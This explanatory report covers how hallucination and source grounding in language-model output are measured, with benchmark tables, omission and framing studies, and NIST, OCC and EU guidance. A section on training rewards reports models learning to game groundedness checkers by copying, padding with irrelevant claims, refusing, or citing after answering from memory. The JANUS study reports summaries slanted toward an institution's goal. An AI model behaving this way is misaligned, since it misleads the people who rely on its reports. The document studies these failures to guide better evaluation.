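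In one example, a model wrote that the question set SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The cited paper is real, but it requires questions whose answers don't change over time.

A program selects the most relevant passages from the text the judge retrieves, up to about 1,500 words, and the judge uses only those. On a sample of just over 120 claims about research papers, the judge's verdicts about content matched people's verdicts 87.9 percent of the time, while the two people agreed with each other 92.5 percent of the time.

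For programming, the judge looks for invented packages and functions, and a single one is enough to fail the whole answer. The table gives hallucination rates in percent.

| Model | Web search | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.2, thinking mode | No | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
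| GPT-5.2, thinking mode | Yes | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |

Without web search, a model has to cite from memory, so the rows with web search are better evidence of how often models go beyond sources they could have read. Search lowered both averages, but it made little difference to GPT-5.2's answers about law, and Claude Opus 4.5 did slightly worse on programming with it.

Most of the remaining errors concerned content. On research questions with web search, 6 to 7 percent of claims failed because of the reference, while 29.5 percent of Claude Opus 4.5's claims and 51.6 percent of GPT-5.2's failed because the content lacked support. This may be partly because the models couldn't open the PDFs they found links to, so they often cited papers they hadn't read in full. GPT-5.2 cited more research papers than Claude Opus 4.5, which cited more encyclopedias.

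### A figure for a late-2026 model

OpenAI published a hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra when it released the model in September 2026, but changed the figure within hours. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) compared archived copies of the announcement. The rate was 4.2 percent in the early copies and 2 percent by 5:20 that afternoon. OpenAI also lowered the rate for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2 to 9.4 percent. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of performance.

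This rate may not measure grounding in a supplied document, so it should not be compared with the scores above. The correction also lowered an older model's rate by almost 3 points, which is more than Astra's revised rate.

### Why the rates differ so much

Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 13.6 percent on Vectara's new articles and 61.9 percent on HalluHard without web search, and it failed 31.0 percent of the time on FACTS Grounding. These figures aren't directly comparable because the three tests measure different things.

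| | FACTS Grounding, version 2 | Vectara's new test | HalluHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is scored | A whole answer | A whole summary | A claim, or a whole answer about programming |
| Effect of one unsupported claim | The answer fails | The summary fails if its score drops below 0.5 | One claim fails |
| Source | One supplied document | One supplied article | Works the model cites |
| Checker | Two LLM judges | HHEM | An LLM judge with web search |
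| Refusal to answer | Counts as a failure | Left out | Adds no claims |

Counting refusals as failures can raise a model's rate from about 1 percent to more than 10 percent. Ecosyste.ms lists a rate of 1.1 percent on Vectara's old articles for Kimi K2, which answered 89.5 percent of the time. If its refusals had counted as failures, as they do in FACTS Grounding, the rate would have been 11.5 percent.

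The choice of texts and checker can have a similar effect. o3-mini-high had a rate of 0.8 percent on Vectara's old articles but 12.5 percent in the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), which used FaithJudge and different texts. The rate also depends on how difficult the questions are. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5 models had a rate of around 1 percent on LongFact, a test about well-documented topics, even without web search. GPT-5 had a rate of 71.8 percent on HalluHard.

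### From single claims to whole reports

A low error rate for claims can still mean that many reports contain an error. If a share *p* of claims is unsupported and errors are independent, the chance that a report with *n* claims is wholly grounded is

P(wholly grounded) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If 2 percent of claims are unsupported, a 30-claim report has a 55 percent chance (0.98³⁰) of being fully grounded. The table gives this chance for other error rates and report lengths.

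| Unsupported claims | 10 claims | 30 claims | 100 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 97% | 90% |
| 1% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 2% | 82% | 55% | 13% |
| 5% | 60% | 21% | 1% |

For 95 percent of 30-claim reports to be wholly grounded, only about one claim in 600 could be unsupported.

The same performance can therefore produce very different scores depending on whether claims or whole answers are scored. If 2 percent of claims were unsupported, 26 percent of answers with 15 claims would contain at least one unsupported claim. Gemini 2.5 Pro's failure rate on FACTS Grounding is also 26 percent, but its actual rate of unsupported claims could be higher or lower than 2 percent, since the FACTS figure also reflects judges' mistakes and answers that didn't address the request.

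Errors tend to cluster. On HalluHard, for example, 3 to 20 percent of the wrong references in a model's first answer appeared again later in the conversation. When errors cluster, the same number of them affects fewer reports. Suppose 100 reports contain 30 claims each, and 60 of the 3,000 claims are unsupported. If the errors are independent, they affect about 45 reports. If every faulty report has three errors, they affect only 20. An operator who needs the error rate for whole reports should measure it directly, because the rate for claims doesn't show how the errors are distributed.

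### Do reasoning models do better?

Results are mixed on whether reasoning models go beyond their sources more often than other models. Vectara points out that several models known for reasoning had hallucination rates above 10 percent on its new articles, while the small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate. But on the old articles, the reasoning model o3-mini-high had one of the lowest rates. On FACTS Grounding, the reasoning model o3 scored 9 points below GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason at length before answering, but two other reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, were among the top three.

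These comparisons are between different models, so they can't isolate the effect of reasoning. Fan and colleagues varied the reasoning effort within individual models, testing them on HalluHard's legal questions without web search.

| Model | Reasoning effort | Claims hallucinated (%) | Claims extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 46.4 | 1,267 |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 28.8 | 1,449 |
| GPT-5.2 | Medium | 33.5 | 1,472 |
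| GPT-5.2 | High | 25.7 | 1,477 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Low | 46.2 | 1,184 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Medium | 44.7 | 1,389 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | High | 44.8 | 1,454 |

Some reasoning lowered GPT-5.2's hallucination rate a lot, but more reasoning did not consistently lower it further. Claude Opus 4.5's rate barely changed, but its answers contained more claims at high reasoning effort, so the number of hallucinated claims in the sample rose from about 547 to 651. A reasoning model can therefore have the same error rate per claim and still produce more reports that contain an error.

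This experiment tested recall from memory, so it may not predict how reasoning affects a summary of a supplied document. When summarizing, a model that reasons more may also draw more conclusions, which Vectara's prompt forbids. Running the same model on the same documents with and without reasoning would test this.

### What the tests leave out

None of the three tests covers logs, databases or agents' reports of their own work. FACTS Grounding also excludes tasks that need mathematics, logical reasoning or expert knowledge, so its scores are little evidence of whether a model draws sound conclusions from a technical document. HalluHard's claim-based test extracts only claims that come with a reference, so invented claims without one don't affect the rate.

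The tests also do little to account for omissions. FACTS Grounding rejects answers that are too vague to be useful, but Vectara reports only the average length of summaries, so a model could improve its Vectara rate by writing less, as with FActScore. None of the three tests weights errors by their potential harm.

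## Can a text pass the checks and still mislead?

Most checkers test only the claims that a text makes. This version of the login summary would pass:

"One address made 14 failed logins. A login succeeded at 02:31. The server runs OpenSSH 8.9."

The log supports all three claims, so the summary scores 100 percent under FActScore's formula (supported claims divided by all claims), while the original scored 60 percent. But many readers would still think that someone guessed a password, because the summary leaves out that the successful login came from a different address. In one respect the summary is worse than the original, because it no longer contains a false claim that a checker could flag.

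A text can also be unhelpful or misleading because of copying, filler or the way it arranges facts. The table shows four bad answers to the question "Did anyone break into the server?"

| Problem | Example answer | Why it fails the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | One address made 14 failed logins. A login succeeded at 02:31. | It leaves out that the addresses differ |
| Copying | The lines of the log, word for word | The reader still has to work out the answer |
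| Filler | The server keeps a log. The log lists logins. | The claims are true but useless |
| Arrangement | Fourteen logins failed. At 02:31, one succeeded. The log contains two addresses. | The order suggests that the guessing worked |

### Measuring what a text leaves out

*Coverage* is the share of the source's important facts that a text states correctly. F1 can combine coverage with precision, which here means the share of the text's claims that the source supports. The formula is the same as for checkers, with coverage in place of recall.

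Suppose an analyst lists ten facts that a report about a busier night should contain. A short report makes 3 claims, all of which are supported, and each states one of the ten facts. A longer report makes 12 claims, 10 of which are supported, and states 8 of the facts.

| Report | Precision (%) | Coverage (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 claims | 100 | 30 | 46 |
| 12 claims | 83 | 80 | 82 |

The short report has higher precision, but the long one has a higher F1. F1 doesn't settle which is better, because it treats all facts and all errors alike. If one of the long report's two unsupported claims is about a break-in that never happened, the analyst might prefer the short one. So it is best to report precision and coverage as well as F1.

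#### A source with a complete list of facts

Coverage is hard to measure because few sources come with a list of their important facts. Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, used Formula 1 racing, where a program can derive such a list from timing data. For a driver's tire strategy, the list includes the number of stops, the lap of each stop, the changes of tire and the finishing position. The collection covers 7,253 decisions and other episodes from 157 races. Six models explained a sample of them in English, Spanish and Portuguese. An LLM extracted the claims from the explanations, and a program compared them with the facts. The table gives the results for Portuguese.

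| Model | Precision (%) | Coverage (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 88.7 | 46.2 | 60.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 88.6 | 51.1 | 64.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85.5 | 49.5 | 62.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5 | 48.3 | 61.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 85.0 | 49.3 | 62.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.5 | 84.4 | 82.9 |

Claude has the highest F1 by a large margin despite being the least precise model, while the most precise model has the lowest F1. The other five models are so close on F1 that their order means little. Rankings by precision and by F1 also differed in English and Spanish. Grok's low coverage was specific to Portuguese. In English, it stated 83.8 percent of the facts and had the best F1 of the six models, although a content filter had blocked about a third of its requests.

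Asking five of the models to state every fact they could support did not help. Their average coverage in English fell from 60 to 47 percent, mostly because Grok went from 84 to 27 percent. A drop that large is hard to explain and could be a scoring fault, since Santillana reports that failed extractions had counted as zero in an earlier run and briefly reversed a ranking. Without Grok, the average fell only from 55 to 52 percent.

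The pattern also appeared in weather forecasts, but it was weaker because a forecast has only a handful of facts to omit.

Even with a complete list of facts, the check can miss unsupported claims because the program extracts only predefined types of claim. One model named a driver its source didn't name and credited him with a swing in the title race, but its answer still received a perfect precision score.

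#### Sources without such a list

Omissions seem to be a common problem in medical summaries. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians giving feedback on AI-written summaries of patients' records reported missing information more often than invented information. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) give the numbers as 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations across 147 summaries.

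Their own system learns what matters from clinicians' past summaries. They trained a model on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences from a patient's notes a clinician would include. For a new summary, the system takes the 100 highest-ranked sentences, and an LLM judge checks whether the summary covers each one. Two clinicians reviewed the ten strongest candidate omissions for each of 25 summaries. At least one of them confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary, compared with 3.3 when an LLM judged importance. This count is generous because it required only one clinician's agreement. The system could also miss facts that clinicians usually leave out, because it learns from their habits.

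*COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) changes one fact at a time in the source and measures whether a model then assigns the same summary a lower probability. Changing the address of the 02:31 login in the log would leave the misleading summary's probability the same, which suggests that the summary omits the address.

A simpler safeguard for routine reports is a short list of required facts. Requiring every report to give the address of each successful login would have caught this omission.

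### True claims that suggest a false conclusion

A text can include every important fact and still mislead through their order or wording. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) tested order with 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. An LLM split each summary into events, a program shuffled them, and the LLM wrote a smooth new text in the shuffled order. In their example, Mike is violent towards Amy before she leaves him and goes out with John. In the altered version, she goes out with John first, which seems to cause the violence.

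The researchers measured how often a checker scores the faithful summary above the altered one, where guessing gives 50 percent. FActScore, using GPT-4o mini, reached 50.5 percent because it checks each fact separately and the individual facts hadn't changed. GPT-4o mini reached 64.2 percent when it judged the whole text. Their own method, DoveScore, checks each fact and then compares the order of events with the source. It reached 65.3 percent, which is 14.8 points above FActScore but only 1.1 points above judging the whole text. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, and current models may find these changes easier to detect.

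Wording is harder to check because the text may contain no false statement, even about the order of events. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 models 160 scenarios, each with three facts in favor of a choice and three against it. Each model wrote a neutral summary and another for an institution with a goal, such as increasing enrollment in a health plan. The researchers never asked the models to mislead.

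The goal barely affected which facts the models included. They reported 98.5 percent of the unfavorable facts when they had a goal and 99.6 percent when they didn't. But favorable facts were about 11 percentage points more likely to come before unfavorable ones, and an LLM judge found that the wording of all 12 models shifted towards the institution's goal. In the health plan example, an annual limit of $8,900 on a family's costs became "just $8,900", and a rule that the plan covers outside providers only in listed emergencies became an "emergency safety net". A checker could have caught the added claim that the rule keeps premiums low, but not the change of tone.

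Two annotators noticed some of these shifts when they compared the neutral and goal-driven versions without knowing which was which. They said the goal-driven version gave too favorable an impression in 56 percent of their judgments on the 25 pairs with the largest measured shifts, compared with 14 percent on the 25 pairs with the smallest.

Asking a model directly whether a text misleads by omission has had mixed results. In tests on news previews, *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) found that ordinary models missed many misleading omissions, while reasoning models caught more but raised more false alarms. An operator who suspects a slant can instead generate a neutral summary from the same facts and compare the text with it, as Giannouris and colleagues did.

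### When the score becomes a training reward

Developers can use a checker's score as a reward in reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, the checker scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ideally, the model learns to stay closer to its sources. But it may also learn to exploit whatever the checker overlooks, which researchers call reward hacking.

#### Copying

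Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, studied a reward equal to the share of supported sentences in an answer. A sentence copied from the source is almost always supported. When Qwen3.5-9B answered questions from a set called ASQA, the sentences it wrote itself were unsupported 3.7 times as often as those it copied. The reward can be written as

reward = *w* + *r* × (*c* − *w*)

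where *w* is the share of the model's own sentences that the source supports, *c* is the same share for copied sentences, and *r* is the share of sentences that are copied. Suppose that *w* is 90 percent and *c* is 98 percent. If the model copies 70 percent of its sentences instead of 40, the reward rises from 93.2 to 95.6 percent, although its own writing is no more reliable.

The researchers trained the model with GRPO, a common algorithm that compares several answers to the same question and reinforces the better ones. They then tried two defenses, a penalty for moving away from the model's original behavior (a KL penalty) and a penalty for copying. They also tried DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. In the table, an "empty" sentence is one that the question alone supports, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song.

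| Training | Reward (%) | Words copied (%) | Words per answer | Empty sentences (%) | Refusals (%) | Expected answers found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 74 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8 | 14 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8 | 37 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.2 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4 | 56 | 16.9 | 1.7 | 41.8 |

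GRPO alone almost maximized the reward, but the model had learned to copy a sentence or so and stop. Each penalty led to a different shortcut. With the copy penalty, for example, the model refused to answer most questions.

Part of the problem is that GRPO gives every sentence in an answer the same credit. A copied sentence benefits from appearing in a high-scoring answer, and a good sentence suffers in a low-scoring one. Pham and colleagues propose *Authored-Sentence Credit*, which rewards a sentence only if it meets three conditions:

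- Less than half of it is copied, counting only runs of five or more words.
- The question alone does not support it.
- The source passages support it. The credit is larger if the checker is more confident.

The method then compares each sentence with all the others written for the same question, so copied, empty and unsupported sentences always rank last.

The evaluation covered four models and five sets of questions, and used checkers that had played no part in training. In the median case, training reduced the error rate of the sentences the model wrote itself by 38 percent and increased the number of those sentences that were supported by 46 percent. People also reviewed answers from one model and found 24.8 percent of its sentences unsupported after training, compared with 33.2 percent before.

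One gap in the rule is that it counts a close paraphrase as the model's own writing, although the trained models produced fewer near-copies in most cases. But they refused less often when the passages didn't contain the answer, even though refusing would have been better. The largest model tested had 9 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to much larger ones.

#### Filler and padding

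A reward that counts supported claims can encourage irrelevant ones. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* compared five training methods on the same model, Llama 3.1 8B. One of them, FactGRPO, uses a reward whose main part is

supported claims / (1 + all claims)

An answer with 8 supported claims out of 10 scores 8/11, or 0.73. Adding ten true but irrelevant claims raises the score to 18/21, or 0.86. The full reward also includes a relevance judgment, but this had little influence, and the reward still rose with the number of irrelevant claims.

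This shows that filler raises the reward, but not that training increased filler. About 36 percent of FactGRPO's biographies contained filler, at the low end of the range for the methods that wrote long answers (36 to 46 percent). The researchers also gave FactGRPO only about a tenth of its published training. Apart from one small gain for FactGRPO, none of the five methods clearly improved on the untrained model. A method called FAITH had the highest precision on biographies, but only because its answers became so short that they averaged only 0.4 supported claims.

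For all the methods that wrote long answers, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on general requests when an LLM removed irrelevant claims before scoring. The true drops are probably smaller, because human reviewers agreed with only 55 percent of the removals they checked.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that training can cause padding. In its task, a set of rules allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the user's role, and a model explains each decision by naming the features that caused it. A program can score every explanation exactly because it has the correct features for each decision.

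The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a lenient checker, which tested only whether the named features were enough to determine the decision and did not penalize extra ones. The checker's score ended at 0.94, but the exact score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. In one late answer, the model named eight features when only three mattered. Training on the exact score instead raised that score to 0.87. The size of the effect varied between repeated runs, but training with the lenient checker did worse than training on the exact score every time.

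Rewarding only coverage of the relevant features also led to padding. Coverage should therefore be rewarded together with precision, as F1 does.

### Should groundedness be part of the reward?

These failures might seem a reason to leave groundedness out of training and reward only correct answers. Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) tested this in *MedAgent-R1* with a medical agent that searches for evidence, summarizes it with citations and answers a question. They counted a claim as unsupported if it had no citation or if its citation did not support it. "Evidence F1" compares the agent's claims with lists of evidence written by physicians.

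| Training | Correct answers (%) | Unsupported claims (%) | Evidence F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating good examples | 69.6 | 16.5 | 65.1 |
| Then rewarding only correct answers | 74.6 | 31.8 | 58.7 |
| Then rewarding groundedness as well | 75.1 | 4.7 | 82.6 |

Rewarding an agent only for correct answers made it more accurate but nearly doubled its rate of unsupported claims. It apparently learned to answer from memory and add citations afterwards. When the researchers replaced the evidence with irrelevant text, its accuracy fell by only 5 points, compared with 17 for the agent also rewarded for groundedness.

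The better reward gives credit for a correct answer only if the cited evidence supports every claim. It also favors stronger support and relevant searches, and penalizes extra searches. Without the rule that every claim must have support, 12.8 percent of claims were unsupported, even though the reward still included a groundedness score.

So ignoring groundedness can be as harmful as rewarding it badly. Training on groundedness worked best when the reward also required something the model could not achieve by copying or staying silent, such as a correct answer or sentences in its own words. However, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may miss misleading emphasis and omitted caveats, so an agent could still learn to mislead in those ways.

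#### A measure that stays out of training

Developers can't tell from the reward alone whether training has exploited it, so they need a measure that isn't part of the reward. Averaged over all models and question sets in the study of copying, GRPO with a KL penalty had a higher reward than Authored-Sentence Credit (92.7 compared with 90.6), but two LLM judges preferred the answers from Authored-Sentence Credit in about 56 percent of comparisons.

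The separate measure should use a different checker, preferably from another model family, and a sample of claims labeled by people. Answer length, copied words, refusals and coverage should also be tracked, because a change in any of them can reveal a shortcut. These figures are best kept separate, because a combined score can hide a decline in one of its parts. In the medical study, an overall quality score rose from 3.42 to 3.65 out of 5 when only correct answers earned a reward, but its factual support component fell from 3.25 to 2.82.

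Developers can also test a checker before training begins. Arunkumar and colleagues showed each checker pairs of explanations whose exact scores they knew, and counted how often it preferred the worse one. The lenient checker did so 21 percent of the time, and a checker that looked only at the final decision did so 50 percent of the time, no better than random guessing. For ordinary text, a developer could write a good answer along with copied, padded and vague versions of it. If the checker scores the padded version highest, training on that checker will probably produce padded text.

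Even a separate measure becomes less useful if developers use it repeatedly to choose between versions of a model, because they will tend to pick versions that happen to score well because of its mistakes. Developers can avoid this by keeping a final set of human-labeled answers that nobody looks at until the choice is made.

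## What do risk frameworks require?

A risk framework is a document that helps organizations identify, measure and reduce the risks of a technology. The main US government framework for AI is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurements and standards. It is voluntary and covers every sector and use of AI. Organizations that follow it are expected to show that a system works as intended, but they decide what to measure and what result is good enough.

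### The characteristics that bear on groundedness

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework, lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. Three are relevant to groundedness, which is not itself on the list: "valid and reliable", "accountable and transparent", and "explainable and interpretable". The other four concern safety, security, privacy and fairness.

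"Valid and reliable" is the closest, and NIST treats it as the base for the others. The chapter takes its definitions from international standards:

- *Validation* means confirming, with "objective evidence", that a system meets the requirements for a specific intended use.
- *Reliability* is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions.
- *Accuracy*, which contributes to validity, is closeness to "the true values or the values accepted as being true".

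Accuracy in this sense is about truth, so a summary that faithfully repeats a source's mistake is grounded but inaccurate. Validation instead depends on the intended use. If a tool is meant to report what a document contains, its operator can make groundedness the requirement and validate the tool against that.

NIST also advises that accuracy figures come with a description of the test method and a realistic test set that represents the expected use. The measures should include false positive and false negative rates, and they should reflect that some failures do more harm than others. The share of supported claims doesn't reflect these differences in harm because it counts every claim equally.

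"Accountable and transparent" means people who use a system can get information about it and its outputs. Linking each claim in a report to its source helps with this because readers can then check the claim. A linked claim can still be wrong, and the chapter similarly warns that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate.

"Explainable and interpretable" concerns how a system reached its output and what the output means to the user. This is less closely related to groundedness, because a source can support a claim that the model wrote from memory. The citation tests also showed that a model's own account of which source it used is weak evidence.

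### Confabulation as an official term

NIST's Generative AI Profile (2024) applies the agency's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* to models that generate text, images and other content. It describes 12 risks and suggests actions to manage them. One of the risks is *confabulation*, NIST's term for hallucination. According to a footnote, some commenters objected to "hallucination" because it attributes a human characteristic to a machine.

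The definition covers three kinds of output:

1. false or erroneous content that the system presents confidently
2. output that diverges from the prompt or other input
3. output that contradicts what the system said earlier in the same context

Only the second kind compares the output with a source. In the login example, the claim that the address with the failed logins logged in successfully at 02:31 diverges from the log, so it is a confabulation. The claim that OpenSSH 8.9 has a known critical flaw is harder to classify, because the log contains nothing about flaws and the profile doesn't specify whether a true claim that is absent from the input diverges from it. Two organizations that report a "confabulation rate" could therefore classify every such claim differently.

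### Suggested actions on sources and citations

Each suggested action in the profile has a code that begins with the abbreviation for one of the framework's four functions: govern (GV), map (MP), measure (MS) or manage (MG). These are the actions most relevant to groundedness.

| Action | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| GV-1.3-002 | Set minimum thresholds for performance and review them before approving a release |
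| MP-2.3-001 | Compare output with known correct data, using several evaluation methods |
| MP-2.3-003 | Use and document fact-checking techniques, especially when information comes from multiple or unknown sources |
| MS-2.5-003 | "Review and verify sources and citations in GAI system outputs", both before release and during monitoring |
| MS-2.13-001 | Estimate the errors in the measurements, and show that each one measures what it should |
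| MG-4.1-002 | Monitor the system after release, particularly for confabulation and some security risks |
| MG-4.3-002 | Record reported errors, near misses and harm |

MS-2.5-003 is the most direct of these ("GAI" stands for generative AI). But it doesn't define "verify", which could mean checking that a cited page exists, that it is on the right topic, or that it supports the statement. The deep research agents described earlier did far better at citing pages that exist than at citing pages that support their statements, yet an operator who only tested the links could say that it had followed MS-2.5-003. The action also doesn't address claims without a citation.

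The profile uses the word "grounded" in another sense. MS-2.5-005 suggests verifying that the *data* used for fine-tuning or retrieval is grounded, not the model's output. Many other actions concern "content provenance", which means the origin and history of digital content, such as whether a model generated an image. Even a perfect record of a report's origin doesn't show whether its claims are supported.

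All of these actions are voluntary. NIST points out that not every action is relevant to every organization, so a model's developer and a company that uses the model may reasonably choose different ones.

### The unfinished revision

NIST is revising the framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) listed the revised framework as still to come. The agency appears not to have published it by early December 2026, so version 1.0 is still the one to use. NIST is due to update *Measure*, part of its playbook of practical advice, only after the framework.

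The planned deletions probably won't affect citation checking, because MS-2.5-003 comes under confabulation and mentions none of the three subjects. The actions on fact-checking and comparison with correct data come under "information integrity", a heading that covers misinformation, so a later revision of the profile might reword them.

Since an executive order in the fall of 2026, some US agencies have replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", which may affect searches for these documents. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), last changed in September 2026, has the new title but still lists the framework under its old name.

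### Later guidance on measurement

Three newer NIST documents deal with how to test AI systems. None is specifically about groundedness, but their advice applies to it.

| Document | Status | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| AI 800-2 | Draft, January 2026 | Running and reporting automated benchmarks |
| AI 800-3 | Finished report, February 2026 | Statistical analysis of benchmark results |
| AI 200-2 | Draft, August 2026 | Designing an evaluation for a particular use |

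#### Choosing and running a benchmark

AI 800-2 is for technical staff who evaluate language models and agents. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, AI 800-2 groups its practices into three stages: defining the objective and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analyzing and reporting the results. Comments on the draft closed on March 31, 2026, and NIST doesn't seem to have issued a final version.

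The first stage, defining the objective, matters a lot for groundedness. A company whose tool summarizes supplied documents would learn more from FACTS Grounding, which supplies the document, than from HalluHard, where models have to find their own sources. The same model can have very different error rates on the two benchmarks, so someone who chose a benchmark before defining the objective could get either result.

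#### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3) distinguishes two kinds of accuracy that a single score often blurs together. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a model does on a fixed set of questions. *Generalized accuracy* is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are less certain because they also depend on which questions happened to be in the test.

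Suppose people review 300 findings from a security tool and judge 285 of them to be fully supported. For those 300 findings, the result is simply 95 percent, apart from any mistakes in the labels. As an estimate for all similar findings, it has a standard error of

standard deviation of the results / √n = √(0.95 × 0.05 / 300) ≈ 0.013

The 95 percent confidence interval extends about twice that in each direction, from roughly 92.5 to 97.5 percent. It is valid only if the 300 findings are a random sample, and it is too narrow if many of them come from the same few programs and share the same errors.

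NIST also demonstrates a more elaborate statistical model on the results of 22 language models. This method makes more assumptions but often gives narrower intervals, and it can separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. In one comparison, language models averaged about 83 percent on both a set of questions about simple tables and a set of logic problems, but their results varied more between attempts at the same question on the logic problems.

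If a tool makes the same mistake every time it reads a certain kind of code, running it again won't reduce unsupported claims, so the operator has to fix the tool or exclude that code. If its mistakes vary between runs, comparing several runs could expose many of them.

#### Designing a test for one use

NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2, 2026) describes a four-stage method for building a customized assessment (TEVV stands for "test, evaluation, verification and validation"). NIST argues that AI has too many uses for one fixed method. An assessment consists of "Events" and "Tools" that produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts an organization wants to measure. For a security tool, one block might be groundedness, an event might be a review of code with known flaws, and a tool might be an automatic checker. The draft was open for comment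 until October 6, 2026.

NIST also released draft templates for public documentation of AI systems in July 2026. These concern transparency more than accuracy, but test results would be easier to compare if there were a standard place to publish them.

### Banking guidance and EU law

Guidance for a single industry could be more specific. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), a US bank regulator, has written a framework to help its examiners judge how banks use generative AI and AI agents. Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of a failure increase. By this standard, a simple program that can start payments may need stricter controls than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

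The same reasoning applies to unsupported claims. A wrong detail in a draft that an analyst will rewrite matters less than the same detail in a report that automatically triggers a decision. One of the six headings in the OCC's advice is "assurance", meaning evidence that controls continue to work, including testing, documentation and independent challenge. Neither the principle nor the six headings set an accuracy threshold.

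A footnote in the document states that AI helped to prepare the framework and that a person reviewed, edited and approved the content. Readers learn from this general assurance who is responsible for the text, but not how the reviewer checked it or how many errors they found.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, which is binding law, requires high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no figure. It also requires the instructions that come with a system to state its accuracy and the metrics used, so a buyer can at least see what the provider measured. Like NIST's definition, the article refers to accuracy and not to support from a source.

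### Turning "valid and reliable" into evidence

Suppose a company operates a tool that reads code and writes security findings, like the earlier report about `read_name`. A customer asks it to show that the tool is valid and reliable. Nobody can test this until the company defines the intended use and a requirement, for example:

"At least 98 percent of the findings we release contain only claims that the code or a recorded test supports."

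This requirement covers only groundedness. The company needs a second requirement that the findings be vulnerabilities, because most of the OSS Scanner reports to curl described real problems that were not vulnerabilities. If customers expect the tool to find most of the flaws in their code, the company needs a third, for how many of the flaws it finds, since a tool that reports very little can easily be well grounded.

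The table lists the evidence that would count towards the first requirement.

| Evidence | What the company should show | Related NIST action |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | The rules for judging support, including likely inferences and outside facts | MS-2.8-002: document the instructions to annotators |
| Labeled sample | Random findings from the customer's kind of code, which people judged without seeing the checker's verdict | MS-1.3-003: use reviewers who did not develop the system |
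| Checker error rates | The shares of unsupported and supported findings that it flags, with their uncertainty | MS-2.13-001: estimate measurement error |
| Human review | Who reviews flagged findings, what they can see, and how often they are wrong | MG-3.2-008: use human moderation where models perform poorly |
| Monitoring | Regular samples and a record of errors that customers report | MG-4.1-002 and MG-4.3-002 |

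#### Does the tool meet its requirement?

Suppose the 300 findings in the earlier calculation are drafts. Only 95 percent are fully supported, so the tool fails if the company releases all of them. The company therefore adds a checker, and people review every finding it flags. They remove the unsupported ones and release the rest.

Of 1,000 drafts, about 50 would be unsupported. The result depends on how many of these the checker catches. The table assumes that the reviewers make no mistakes.

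| Unsupported drafts caught by the checker | Unsupported findings released | All findings released | Supported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 960 | 99.0 |
| 60% | 20 | 970 | 97.9 |
| 44% | 28 | 978 | 97.1 |

The tool passes at a catch rate of 80 percent and narrowly fails at 60 percent. The last row shows the lower limit on the catch rate for a checker that caught eight of ten unsupported findings, so a test with only ten such findings can't show that the tool meets its requirement.

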